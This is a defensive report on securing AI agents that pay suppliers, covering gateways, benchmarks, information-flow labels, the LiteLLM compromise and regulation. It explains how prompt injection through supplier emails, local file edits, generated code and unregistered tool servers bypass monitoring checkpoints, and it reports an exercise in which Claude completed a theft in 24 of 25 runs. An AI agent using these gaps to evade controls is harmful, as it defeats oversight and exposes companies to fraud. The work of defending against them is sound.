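In the design by Tran and colleagues, an agent registers its role and trust level when it starts. The control plane then decides what the agent may do, and a separate component, the sidecar, enforces that decision. Somebody has to verify what the agent declares, or a compromised agent could claim a role that allows it to make payments. A company comparing these products should therefore ask which component can stop a payment that breaks a rule, and whether the agent has any other way to reach the bank.

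## What a separate layer cannot see or judge

Even if the gateway holds the only bank key, an agent can still cause a bad payment by changing the information that payments depend on. Supporters and critics of middleware disagree about how much of an agent's activity passes through it and whether it can tell a wanted action from an unwanted one. A company could measure both, but most published tests measure something else.

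### Actions that never reach the gateway

Suppose the invoice agent runs on the bookkeeper's laptop, where it can change files and run commands without going through the gateway. Suppose also that the accounting system imports supplier details from a spreadsheet every night. An agent misled by an email could replace a supplier's account number in that spreadsheet. The next payment to that supplier would be for an acceptable amount and go to the account on file, so the gateway would approve it.

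Agents also write and run their own code. To match 200 invoices against the accounts, the agent might write a short program and run it in a sandbox. The gateway would receive the resulting payments but not the steps that produced them, so it couldn't detect if the program had swapped two suppliers' amounts.

Locally installed tools leave another gap, since a tool server on the laptop can exchange messages with the client without using the network. Anthropic originally ran these servers inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine. It moved them out because they were harder to audit there, could break when the virtual machine was updated, and sometimes had to work with other programs on the computer, such as databases. It now treats them like any other software a user installs and relies on administrators to decide which ones to allow.

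Employees may also run agents or tool servers that the company doesn't know about. In April 2026, Microsoft listed unregistered tool servers among the risks that its Agent Governance Toolkit only partly covers, and planned better controls for finding them.

Middleware can be installed and still check nothing. According to Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, the company's toolkit allows every action if a developer forgets to load any rules, and the dashboard would still show the agent as "governed". A strict mode prevents this by blocking any action that no rule allows. If the toolkit hits an error while evaluating a rule, it blocks the action.

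### What OpenAgentFlow's results measure

*OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that tries to bring more of these routes under a single checkpoint. The system puts a hook at each place where an agent sends an action to a screen, a programming interface or a tool. It translates every action into a common record of who is acting, on what, with what content, and where that content came from, and checks the record before the action takes effect. Ordinary code applies the rules and compares the content with sensitive values that appeared earlier in the session, and language models judge what the code can't settle. A new route needs its own hook and translator, but the rules stay the same.

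Chen and colleagues state that their guarantee covers only actions that pass through these hooks. They also exclude any user intent that nobody has recorded as trusted information for the checkpoint. Within those limits, they report these results:

| Test | Cases | Unsafe actions blocked | Safe actions wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' main suite | 300 | 95.35% | 7.81% |
| Researchers' wider threat suite | 200 | 96.08% | 6.38% |
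| AgentDojo-Traj, a public benchmark | 1,220 | 96.59% | 1.96% |
| Live runs on an emulated Android phone | 98 | 82.50% | 3.45% |

Results from the main suite give some support to keeping a shared record of the session. An existing monitor, AgentSpec, got 279 of the 300 cases right when the researchers gave it the session's history, against 282 for OpenAgentFlow. The difference is small, so most of the benefit may come from having the history in one place, whichever product reads it.

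The researchers also tested the language model on the public benchmark without the rest of OpenAgentFlow. Based on their percentages, the model alone caught 347 of 352 unsafe actions, seven more than the full layered system, but it also stopped 99 of 868 safe ones, compared with 17. A company would have to decide whether interrupting far less legitimate work is worth missing a few more unsafe actions, and for payments it may not be.

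On the phone, about one attack in six got through. This weaker result matters because the agents there were acting, while the other tests used prepared cases. The researchers planned 100 runs but excluded two from the rates because they left no usable record at the checkpoint. That is reasonable when the aim is to test decisions, but the percentages in the table cover only actions that reached the checkpoint. They cannot show how many actions would never reach it in an ordinary deployment.

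### Closing the other routes

A company can answer the coverage objection by blocking every network route except the one through the gateway. If the laptop can connect only to the gateway, the agent has little use for a forgotten bank key or an unknown tool server on the internet. Aviatrix, which sells cloud firewalls, offers a plug-in that turns policies written for Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, the newer rule layer of Microsoft's toolkit, into firewall rules. Aviatrix claims that an agent that ignores its own policy still can't reach an unauthorised tool.

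A firewall can't stop an agent from editing a spreadsheet on the same machine. It also can't detect which functions the agent uses at a permitted address unless it can inspect the request, as the leak from Claude Cowork through Anthropic's own servers showed.

Another answer is to enforce the rule again in the tool. Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, draw on experience at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, where a wrong command could damage an instrument. They advise developers never to rely on the agent for physical safety. The tool should validate each command and keep it within operating limits, unless the instrument's firmware or control library already enforces those limits. The tool should also reject commands to busy equipment. A human operator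 must be able to override the agent immediately.

Du and colleagues also recommend giving agents a few high-level tools. An agent that needs images at certain positions should get one tool that takes them, rather than having to move motors, open shutters and collect detector data through separate calls. The invoice company could do the same with a payment tool that accepts only an invoice number and looks up the supplier, account and amount itself. A misled model could still choose the wrong invoice, but it couldn't enter a fraudster's account number.

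These recommendations come from practice, not from a test of how many accidents they prevent. Their main advantage for coverage is that a limit in the tool applies to every call, whatever its route, even if it comes from an unregistered agent. But a company with thirty tools must maintain its rules in thirty places, which is the work a gateway was supposed to save. Some of those tools also belong to outside firms that may not offer the necessary setting.

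A third answer is to control or watch the machine itself. A monitor in the operating system can detect a changed file or a new program even if the agent never uses the network. Many companies already run endpoint security software, which watches employees' computers for signs of an attack, and could extend it to agents.

Isolating an agent can also keep out the software meant to monitor it. Claude Cowork's virtual machine, for example, kept out security software that some customers need to meet their compliance requirements. Anthropic later moved the agent's main loop out of the virtual machine so that a failure there wouldn't make the whole product unusable. This change and the relocation of local tool servers should let the security software observe more of the agent's activity. But the code that the agent writes still runs inside the virtual machine, and running that code is among the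 activities a security team would most want to watch.

Monitoring also shows little about what an action means. Endpoint software might record that the agent changed the supplier spreadsheet at 14:05, but an employee doing ordinary work would leave much the same record. A simple restriction is better than surveillance here. Cowork can attach a user's folder as read-only, or let the agent write to it but not delete anything. If the invoice agent can only read the import folder, it can't change the account numbers there.

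A gateway's coverage is the share of the effects of agents' actions that match a gateway decision. Microsoft notes that its toolkit's logs record what an agent attempted and whether the toolkit allowed it, but not whether the action succeeded. To measure coverage, a company would therefore have to start with the bank's list of completed payments, the changes in the accounting system and the files that agents altered on a sample of machines, then look for a gateway decision that matches each payment, change and file.

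If the company found a match for every payment in a sample of 2,000, the true share of unchecked payments could still be as high as about 0.15%, at 95% confidence, assuming that those payments were typical. An attacker would look for an untypical route, so the company would also need testers who tried to cause the same effects through local files, generated code, local tools and an unregistered agent. If neither test produced an unmatched effect, the coverage objection would be weak for that deployment. If most unmatched effects came from local files, the company would gain more from restricting the machine than from extending the gateway.

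### Permitted calls with a forbidden result

Even if every call passes through a checkpoint, the checkpoint may still fail to recognise harm. Suppose an agent is allowed to update supplier records, since phone numbers and bank details do change, and to pay up to 5,000 dollars to the account on file. A forged email gives new bank details for a supplier. The agent updates the record and then pays an invoice for 3,200 dollars. Both calls are within its permissions, but together they send the money to the fraudster.

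Even a rule that compares the payment with the accounting system would pass, because the accounting system would now return the fraudster's number. Companies have long guarded against this by not letting the same employee both change bank details and release payments. A gateway can enforce the equivalent for agents, for example by requiring a person to approve the first payment to any new account. But somebody has to think of the dangerous combination first, and ten tools can form 90 ordered pairs and 720 ordered triples of different tools, even ignoring what the calls contain.

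As of April 2026, Microsoft's toolkit could not yet recognise harmful combinations of permitted actions. Its list of limitations includes the example of an agent that is allowed to read a database and post to Slack, and could therefore publish the customer list in a public channel. Microsoft suggests blocking text patterns that look like personal data and limiting the number of calls. A pattern filter can catch an email address or a card number, but it could easily miss a reworded summary of a confidential document.

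Since then, Microsoft has published *Information-flow control*, which describes a method for following data from one call to the next. Every piece of data gets labels for who may read it and whether it comes from a trusted source. When an agent combines several pieces, the result gets the strictest combination of their labels. Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with the destination and allows the call, blocks it or asks a person.

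In Microsoft's example, Alex's agent answers his mail. Priya has sent him sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to know them yet, has written as well. Only people who could read both messages may read an answer based on both:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

Marco isn't in that set, so the agent can't send him the answer without approval. If Priya had copied Marco on her message, the set would be {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could send him the answer automatically. The same method would stop the invoice agent from telling one supplier what the company pays another, even though it is allowed to read all invoices and write to all suppliers.

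Labels address a weakness in OpenAgentFlow, which recognises a sensitive value by matching it with one that appeared earlier. Matching works for a phone number with different spacing, but Chen and colleagues report that deliberately disguised values were a main source of errors. A label stays attached however the agent rewrites the information. However, labels cause more false alarms, because a label on the agent's whole context also covers information that the agent read and never used. An invoice agent that first reads the entire mailbox might then need approval for every reply it sends.

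Trust labels create a bigger problem for this agent. One policy Microsoft proposes bars untrusted data from ever influencing a consequential action. Supplier invoices come from outside the company, so they are untrusted, and paying them is consequential. Applied literally, the policy would block every payment or send it to the bookkeeper.

Microsoft's design can avoid this by never showing the untrusted text to the main model. A separate, quarantined model reads the text and extracts the few facts the task needs. If it can return only an invoice number in a fixed format, the agent can take the account and the amount from the company's own records. The supplier's email would then influence which invoice the agent looks up, but not where the money goes. This is similar to the payment tool that accepts only an invoice number. It works only if the company's records are correct.

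Even with this progress, a separate layer depends on the client for its view of the data, because the client has to attach the labels and carry them from one step to the next. Microsoft designed the Agent Control Specification to keep no memory between decisions, so the software that runs the agent has to describe the complete situation each time, including where the data came from. That software also has to carry out the decision. Keeping no memory lets an auditor replay any decision and get the same answer, but it leaves the rule layer without a record of its own for detecting a missing label.

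Where the toolkit runs adds to this dependence. *Governance at the Speed of Agents* (Siddique, 2026) describes it running in the same process as agents built with Microsoft's own framework, with no separate proxy. That makes its checks fast, but by Anderson's standard it also makes the agent's whole process part of the control. Support for labels is at an early stage. In GitHub's command-line coding client, it is an experimental option that covers only selected GitHub tools. A company can add other tool servers through an open-source gateway, but for each tool it has to describe the output, write a function that passes on the labels, and choose or write a policy. So Microsoft has moved beyond its position in April, but mostly with prototypes that depend on the client.

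Some vendors avoid analysing sequences by fixing the permitted process in advance. Forrester's *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* describes systems that tie the process to a business record such as an invoice number. If the invoice company allowed only one payment per invoice number, the agent couldn't split a 6,000-dollar invoice into two payments of 3,000. It also couldn't pay a legitimate invoice in instalments unless the designer had allowed for it. These constraints don't change once the system is running, and Forrester considers the difficult cases unsolved.

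### A payment within every rule that nobody wanted

A single call can also comply with every rule and still be wrong, for example if the company cancelled the order by phone yesterday. Supporters of model-based checks hope to catch such errors by comparing each action with what the user wants.

In Anthropic's exercise with a deceived employee, Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. Comparing the agent's actions with the request would have found no mismatch, because the request included the harmful step. Anthropic adds that a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same.

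All 25 runs used the same prompt. For that prompt, the 95% interval for the success rate is about 80% to almost 100%, but the exercise can't show how many employees would fall for such a request or how the agent would respond to other requests. The reason for the failure matters more than the rate. A check against the user's intent uses the user's instructions as its standard, so an attacker who controls those instructions also controls the standard.

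Hard limits don't have that weakness, because they apply no matter who asked for the action. At the invoice company, the same attack would be a convincing phone call that leads the bookkeeper to request an urgent payment. A limit of 5,000 dollars per payment would still apply, and a properly shared daily cap of 50,000 dollars would limit the day's losses if the bookkeeper kept complying.

But neither the limits nor the later records would identify the 3,200-dollar payment as fraud. Anthropic warns that once an agent has followed hostile instructions returned by a tool, the log contains only a successful, authorised call. Hard limits cap the damage, so a company has to set them at an amount it can afford to lose.

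Judging intent can still be useful in situations other than the exercise. When the user is honest and well informed, an agent that follows a hostile instruction in a supplier's email does something the user didn't request, and a check that compares the request with the action can detect the difference. This is probably the more common danger for the invoice agent, since strangers can email it at any time, while deceiving the bookkeeper takes more effort.

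### Sending the purpose along with each call

A gateway can compare an action with the user's purpose only if it receives that purpose. The simplest proposal is to state the purpose before the work begins and send it with every call. Siddique describes such a system in Microsoft's toolkit. The agent declares the actions it plans to take, and a person or another system approves the plan. The toolkit checks each action against the plan and confirms at the end that the agent did nothing outside it. When the agent hands part of the work to another agent, that agent can get only a narrower plan.

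The toolkit can refuse an action outside the plan, record it, or apply what Microsoft calls a soft block, which lets the action go ahead but sends an alert and lowers the agent's trust score. The sample code uses the soft block for an agent that declares it will read a balance and transfer up to 1,000, under a plan that expires after five minutes. The sample is only an illustration, but a company that copied it for payments would learn about an unplanned transfer after the money had gone.

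The more detailed the plan, the more protection it gives. If the invoice agent declares "pay suppliers up to 5,000 dollars", the plan adds nothing to the existing limit. If it lists eleven payments, each with an invoice number, an account and an amount, ordinary code can refuse a twelfth payment or a changed account number.

But the agent can't write that list until it has read the invoices, and by then a hostile email may have influenced the list. A plan made before the agent reads them would be safe but vague. The best solution is to build the list from the company's accounting records and have the bookkeeper approve it. This makes the agent somewhat less convenient to use, and it still depends on how carefully the bookkeeper reads.

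A digital signature on the plan can solve part of this problem. It lets the gateway or the bank verify that the holder of a particular key approved a particular text, and that nobody has altered the text since. If the text includes a deadline and a run number, the receiver can also reject a plan from last week or from another task. For the list of eleven payments, this is strong protection against a model that departs from the approved plan halfway through.

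A signature doesn't prove that the bookkeeper understood the list, or even read it. If the client signs automatically, the signature proves only that the client held the key. The employee in Anthropic's exercise would presumably have signed the harmful task as readily as they started it. And if the signed text is "pay the invoices that fall due this week", a person or a model must still decide for the gateway whether that includes a disputed invoice, because the signature fixes only the wording. Surapani and colleagues' objection to signed delegations therefore applies to signed purposes too.

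A stated purpose should therefore only narrow what an agent may do. If a signed purpose could override the 5,000-dollar limit, an attacker would need to deceive only one person to exceed it. If the gateway applies both, a false purpose cannot allow anything the limit forbids. Du and colleagues similarly require that, in shared systems at scientific facilities, neither an agent's plan nor an approval it remembers may replace an actual authorisation record.

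Purposes could help with credentials in the same way. One weakness Microsoft lists in its toolkit is that it doesn't withdraw an agent's keys when the agent changes tasks. An agent that needed mail access to collect invoices may still have it while reconciling the accounts, and an attacker could then use that access to send data out. If the mail key were valid only for the approved purpose and expired with it, the gateway could withdraw the key without interpreting what the agent was doing.

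To settle whether a separate layer can judge meaning, researchers would need a set of actions that all comply with the rules but include some the users didn't want. Before the test, users would write down what they wanted and what they would refuse, and keep this record out of the agent's reach. The test would include forged invoices, pairs of calls that are permitted individually but harmful together, and users whom an attacker had deceived. Researchers could then compare fixed limits alone with limits plus labels, and with limits plus a declared purpose. For each, they would count the unwanted actions that went through, the wanted actions the layer blocked, and the questions users had to answer.

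The test would need a realistic mix of safe and unsafe actions. In the public benchmark that OpenAgentFlow used, 352 of 1,220 actions (29%) were unsafe. If only one action in 10,000 were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, the system would stop about 200 safe actions for every unsafe one it caught. A bookkeeper who had to review all of them would soon approve them without reading. Purpose-carrying requests would be worth adding if they stopped more unwanted payments than fixed limits did, without stopping many more safe actions. For deceived users, the test would need to show whether the requests stopped any unwanted payments at all.

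## What a central layer costs and who answers for it

A company that adds a gateway to control its agents also comes to depend on the gateway. At the invoice company, it would hold the keys to the bank, the mailbox and the accounts, read every invoice, and handle every payment. Whoever builds or runs it could lose the keys, expose the invoices or stop payments. The company can reduce each risk, but some remedies increase another.

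### Many keys in one place

Six national cyber agencies warn in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that agent systems attract attackers because they gather prompts, company data and access keys. A gateway in front of thirty tools concentrates the keys further. An attacker who breaks into the gateway may get everyone's access, rather than just the access of one bookkeeper whose laptop was hacked.

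The harm a stolen key can do depends on its type. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from NIST, the US standards institute, explains that a static key doesn't prove who is presenting it, so anyone with a copy can use it. NIST recommends credentials that expire quickly and work for only one service and a narrow purpose. If the gateway obtained a new five-minute credential for each payment, a stolen copy would stop working within five minutes. Anthropic does something similar in Claude Cowork. The user's credentials stay in the computer's protected store, and the virtual machine gets a limited token for each session, which can be revoked without cancelling the user's own access.

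This remedy requires another service to issue the credentials. That service becomes a target too, and payments stop when it fails. The bank also has to accept short-lived credentials. If it offers only a key that lasts a year, the gateway has to store that key. An attacker who controls the gateway while it is running can request new credentials, so the company would still want a payment limit at the bank.

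### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway and library that developers use to access models from many providers. On 24 March 2026, an attacker published two altered versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install Python software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), these versions appear to have contained a program that searched machines for cloud credentials, login keys, database passwords and other secrets. The program encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

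Version 1.82.7 carried the malicious code in the gateway program. Version 1.82.8 added a file that ran every time Python started, according to reports forwarded to a security mailing list that day (Coopersmith, 2026, *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*). The code could therefore steal keys even from a machine that nobody was using as a gateway.

LiteLLM believes the attack began with Trivy, an already compromised security scanner in its release process. It suspects the attackers used stolen credentials to upload the altered versions directly to PyPI, bypassing the normal release checks.

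Accounts differ on how long the versions were available. LiteLLM says they were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* reports that PyPI quarantined them at 13:38, almost three hours after the upload. LiteLLM's warning covers anyone who installed or upgraded the package from PyPI before 16:00, and a company checking its own machines should use that longest period.

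Users who looked for advice on the project's public page may not have found it. FutureSearch, the firm that first alerted PyPI, notes in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that by 13:03 the owner's account had closed the public report as "not planned" and hundreds of bots had flooded the discussion.

LiteLLM removed the packages, hired outside investigators and released no new version until 30 March. It told affected users to replace every credential on their machines. The invoice company could have to replace its keys for the bank, the mailbox, the accounts and both model providers, and hold payments until that was done.

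The incident is weaker evidence against central gateways than it first appears. LiteLLM reports that the attack didn't affect customers who ran its official gateway image, a packaged copy with fixed versions of the other software it needs. It did affect people who installed the library without specifying a version, including some who got it as part of another agent tool. One carefully maintained gateway may therefore have been safer than many separate installations. But if the attacker had altered the official image, each affected company could have lost all the keys in its gateway at once.

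Companies can protect themselves by pinning the version they install and checking the maker's digital signature, which LiteLLM has added to its images since the attack. But a pinned version misses security patches until somebody updates it, so the company needs staff to review each release. A signature proves only that somebody with the maker's key signed the file, so it wouldn't reveal malicious code added before signing.

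Anthropic's custom proxy failed while the standard isolation software around it held, even though Anthropic had concentrated its own review on the newer components. Anthropic attributes the difference to the many years that the isolation software has spent under attack by capable opponents. Buying a popular gateway such as LiteLLM instead of building one may not provide the same protection, because popularity makes a product more attractive to attackers without giving it those years of testing.

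Isolation software keeps a program inside a boundary, while Anthropic's proxy had to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable uses of the same permitted address. Every gateway has to make such distinctions. A company can buy a well-tested program to apply its rules, but the rules will always be custom work.

### The confused deputy

Someone can misuse a gateway's keys without stealing them. They can turn the gateway into a confused deputy, a trusted intermediary induced to use its authority for someone who lacks it. In an example from the six agencies, an employee outside the IT department asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, even though the employee has no right to delete them.

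At the invoice company, a warehouse worker could ask the agent to pay a supplier. If the gateway checks only whether the agent may make payments, it will approve the payment. The gateway also has to check whom the agent is acting for.

The Model Context Protocol's security guidance describes a less obvious version, which affects gateways that connect many clients to an outside service. Suppose the gateway uses a single fixed identity for all its clients when it connects to an online accounting service. The bookkeeper logs in once and agrees to let the gateway use the accounts. The accounting service then stores a cookie in the bookkeeper's browser to record that consent.

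An attacker registers a new client with the gateway, giving their own web address as the place to send login results, and then sends the bookkeeper a link. When the bookkeeper clicks on it, the accounting service finds the cookie and skips its consent screen, so the bookkeeper, who had agreed to let only the gateway in, is never asked about the new client. The gateway sends a login code to the attacker's address, and the attacker exchanges the code for access to the accounts.

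To prevent this, the gateway must keep its own list of the clients each user has approved, and ask the user before sending a new client to the accounting service. The consent page must name the client, the access it requests and the address that will receive the credentials. This extra prompt adds to approval fatigue. The protocol's July 2026 revision deprecates the kind of automatic registration the attack depends on, but gateways that still support it remain vulnerable.

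A related rule prohibits token passthrough, in which a gateway accepts a credential issued for another service and forwards it unchanged. An attacker could then use a stolen credential through the gateway, and the bank might log the request under the wrong party. To follow this rule, the gateway needs separate credentials for the bank, so the company again has the problem of keeping many keys in one place.

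### Confidential traffic

A gateway has to read an invoice amount to check it, and the more it is supposed to check, the more it has to read. The six agencies also recommend recording prompts, tool calls, the agent's use of memory, its reasoning and its decisions. The invoice agent's log would then contain supplier prices, bank details and private emails. NIST adds that access keys often end up unprotected in logs, so a thief who can read only the log may still gain access to the bank.

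The company could run the gateway on its own machines so that the vendor never receives the traffic, but it would then need staff to update the software and guard the log. The company could also record only the tool, the amount, the decision and a fingerprint of the invoice. Those records would show that the gateway checked a payment, but not which sentence in an email misled the agent. A compromise is to keep the full text for a short period and let only a few investigators read it, though a fraud discovered later would be harder to explain.

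The agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs, and that a person review any request to delete them. These measures prevent an agent from hiding a payment, but they don't limit who can read the supplier's emails.

### Outages and delay

If every payment passes through the gateway, none can go out while it is down. A gateway that works 99.9% of the time is out of service for almost nine hours a year. Two copies that failed independently would be down at the same time for only about half a minute a year, but the same faulty update or badly written rule could stop both. The spending counter that the copies share can fail too.

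Letting payments through unchecked during an outage would keep the business running, but an attacker could then switch off the gateway's rules by crashing it. The agencies recommend that agents stop and ask a person when the situation is uncertain, and that some functions stay available if others fail. The invoice agent could keep reading mail through a separate connection and list payments to make later. The bookkeeper could pay an urgent invoice on the bank's website, though without the gateway's checks. Moving Claude Cowork's main loop out of its virtual machine had a similar benefit, because the agent can now help the user find the fault after a crash.

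The sub-millisecond figures for Microsoft's toolkit, *Governed MCP* and AgentWall all come from the systems' own makers, and Microsoft is a vendor. These checks all run on the same machine as the agent, so the figures don't include the time it takes to reach a remote gateway.

If that journey took 20 milliseconds, a run with 100 tool calls would take two seconds longer. Having a language model judge every call would add about 36 seconds, at the 358 milliseconds per call reported for *Governed MCP*. Neither delay matters much to an agent that works overnight, but a bookkeeper waiting for an answer would notice 36 seconds. Anthropic accepts some delay to inspect tool results before the agent reads them, and suggests using a small, fast model. A company could also reserve the model for risky calls, but it would first have to decide which calls are risky. Knowing which tool is called may not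 be enough, because the same tool may change a supplier's phone number or its bank details.

### Changing to another gateway

The longer a company uses a gateway, the more work it takes to replace. A simple payment limit written in Cedar can be moved from AWS's gateway to Microsoft's toolkit with few changes to its logic. Rules about earlier calls may not be transferable at all, because AWS wrote a special language for them. The company would also have to reconnect every tool, replace its credentials and find a way to read its old logs.

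Common standards would reduce this work. NIST points to the Authorization API, also known as AuthZEN, which gives programs a standard way to request a decision from an outside policy service. If the company's tools supported it, the company could replace its policy service without rewriting each connection. But it would then be limited to functions that several products share, and might have to give up the rule that compares a payment with an earlier lookup.

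The company should also keep a set of test payments with the correct decision for each, such as refusing 6,000 dollars or 5,000 pounds. It could run this set on a new product before switching to it, although the set wouldn't cover rules nobody had thought to include. A gateway may also change owners, and OpenAI's dispute with Cursor showed how a change of ownership can put customers' access at risk.

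### What the cyber agencies and NIST ask for

Six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States issued the joint guidance, which CISA (2026), one of the two US agencies, announced on 1 May. The agencies recommend a centralised policy decision point, a service that checks identity and permission for every request. In their example, a support agent checks its permissions only at start-up. After an attacker takes over one of its components, the agent still relies on the old approval and reaches account functions that should have required a new check.

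A service that makes the decisions doesn't have to carry the traffic, so the recommendation doesn't require buying a gateway. The company could run the service itself or rent it from a cloud platform or client vendor, and the agencies don't specify which. They also advise against relying on any single mechanism and call for controls wherever information enters or leaves, including user input, tool calls and the running of the model. No single layer covers all of these points.

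The agencies are more specific about responsibility. They want organisations to define legal accountability in their policies, name who bears the risk, and assign responsibility for errors. System designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when a person must approve an action. The agencies warn that it is hard to establish who caused an error when several agents contribute to a payment and their logs are fragmented. A company therefore has to make sure beforehand that it can link the logs.

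The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data. Paying suppliers hardly fits that description. A cautious company could let the agent prepare payments and have an employee release them, which would also satisfy the agencies' call for human approval of high-impact actions. But these recommendations don't prohibit an agent from making small payments on its own.

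NIST's work is at an earlier stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), Booth, Fisher and colleagues proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could work for agents inside companies. They list standards the project might use, including MCP, and ask reviewers for advice on questions such as how an agent can prove its authority for an action and convey what it intends, and how a company can link an agent's actions to a person's approval.

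*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a talk in November, said the paper had received more than 600 formal responses and still described the demonstration project as planned. The project page of NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, invites comments on a rolling basis.

NIST's blog post is more direct, advising that each agent have its own identity and credentials, linked to the person or system that operates it. If the invoice agent logs in as the bookkeeper, nobody can later tell from the bank's records which of them paid. NIST shares Anthropic's concern about approval fatigue and adds that an agent's questions to the user can become a way to obtain passwords. It describes outside policy services as a way to make permissions more precise but doesn't require a company to use one.

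### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility by what each party does. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that when an agent is built on another company's general-purpose model, the Act regulates the model and the finished agent separately. The model's maker has duties for the model. If the agent counts as high-risk, its supplier and the organisation that uses it, called the deployer, each have their own duties. "Provider" in the Act can therefore mean the model's maker, a client vendor or the invoice company itself.

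*The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, from the agent software industry foundation AAIF, says that a model company's compliance work doesn't cover an agent that someone else builds with the model. A firm that builds an agent and launches it under its own name may count as the provider, while one that only uses an agent is normally a deployer. If the invoice company assembled its agent from two models, a client, and a rented gateway, it might be both provider and deployer. Renting the gateway wouldn't by itself transfer those roles to the gateway's vendor.

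The Act doesn't define "AI agent", but the European Commission considers agents covered, according to a law firm's summary, ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026). The Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act* says that makers of the most powerful models must also account for autonomous use when they manage risks. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary. MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025) reported in December 2025 that the Commission planned to publish guidelines during 2026 on how responsibilities divide along the supply chain.

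An amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. According to the National Law Review, those for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into regulated products. An agent that only pays suppliers probably isn't in a high-risk field, but one that screens job applicants could be.

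The Act's transparency duties have largely applied since 2 August 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026), the final guidelines on these duties address which intermediaries are covered and contain specific wording on agents. A company whose agent writes to suppliers should check the guidelines even if its payment functions aren't high-risk.

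Neither the six agencies nor NIST specifies whether the client, the provider or middleware must hold each control, and the Act assigns its duties to parties instead of software layers. The companies therefore have to settle much of the division in their contracts. The invoice company's contract with a gateway vendor should say who keeps the logs, how quickly the vendor must report a stolen key, and who bears the loss if the gateway approves a payment that breaks a rule.

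### Who gains from each answer

Microsoft and smaller firms that sell middleware benefit when customers distrust model providers. Microsoft's chief executive wants authority over agents kept separate from the supply of models. Rushali's *NIST AI Agent Standards Initiative (CAISI)* explains the US government's work on agent standards, but it appears on the website of the security firm Akto, under a banner advertising Akto's own guardrails for agents. The explanation may be accurate, but Akto profits if readers conclude that they need another layer.

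Model providers benefit when customers keep their controls in the provider's products. A company that has written hundreds of rules for Claude Code can't easily move them to Codex, so each new rule makes it harder to leave. Providers that also sell a client may gain when a rival client loses access to their models, as in the Cursor dispute.

Sellers of identity services have a stake too. When NIST asked how to secure agents, Okta, which sells login and identity systems, called for agents to have "first-class digital identities", according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). GoDaddy, which sells internet domain names, proposed a domain-based naming service for agents. NIST sells no such product, but its blog post draws on public comments and discussions with the industry.

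A claim that serves the speaker's interest can still be true, but one that goes against it deserves more weight. Anthropic had little to gain from revealing that its proxy had failed, so its account of that failure is more persuasive than its statements about how well its models resist attacks. Similarly, LiteLLM's advice to check installations up to 16:00 deserves more weight than its estimate of 40 minutes, which favours LiteLLM.

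The deploying organisation also has its own interests. It may want a gateway partly to show an auditor a certificate or to blame a vendor after a loss. It also saves money if it accepts a vendor's assurance without testing it, although the organisation's suppliers may be the ones who go unpaid when the gateway fails.

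## A deliberate division of control, worked through on one agent

The agencies' guidance and the AI Act leave companies to decide which layer holds each control. Three designs published in 2026 make specific proposals, which differ mainly in whether one layer makes every decision or several decide independently.

### Three published designs

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a single decision point called the reasoning plane. It receives each action an agent proposes, together with the agent's plan, the session history, and the chain of people and agents who delegated the task. It decides once on each action, and the company's existing network, identity system, data stores, and the machine that runs the agent carry out the decision. For a payment, the identity system might issue a short-lived credential while the network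 opens a route to the bank.

Tallam objects to letting each of these systems decide separately because each has only part of the information. The identity system usually identifies the last agent in a chain of delegation, but not the people and agents before it. The network has no record of the agent's plan. Each system could therefore approve its own part of an action that, taken as a whole, breaks the company's rules.

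Koch divides controls into layers by the kind of work they involve. The governance layer sets objectives, thresholds and owners. The design layer determines which tools and credentials the agent gets. The run-time layer checks actions, and the assurance layer covers logs and audits. Koch records the same fields for each control: who acts, the action, the resource, the condition, the decision, the evidence to keep and the accountable owner. In the purchasing example, the first step is to give the agent only procurement tools and narrow credentials, which makes the approved-vendor list much easier to enforce.

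*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Narasimha, 2026) describes a design for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running programs across a cluster of machines. The design has seven technical layers: identity, permissions, isolation, network, tool calls, data and monitoring. It assumes that an attacker fully controls the agent, and it deliberately checks some rules twice. For example, if an agent tries to shut down a service by reducing its running copies to zero, a gateway blocks the request. The API server, which processes changes to the cluster, applies an overlapping rule. The gateway has more context and can block the request earlier, while the API server's rule still applies if an attacker uses a stolen credential to bypass the gateway.

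Tallam wants the other systems to stop making their own decisions, whereas Narasimha wants the API server to decide again. Du and colleagues are closer to Narasimha. They recommend a central hub where agents find tools, but want each underlying system to keep its authority and enforce its own permissions.

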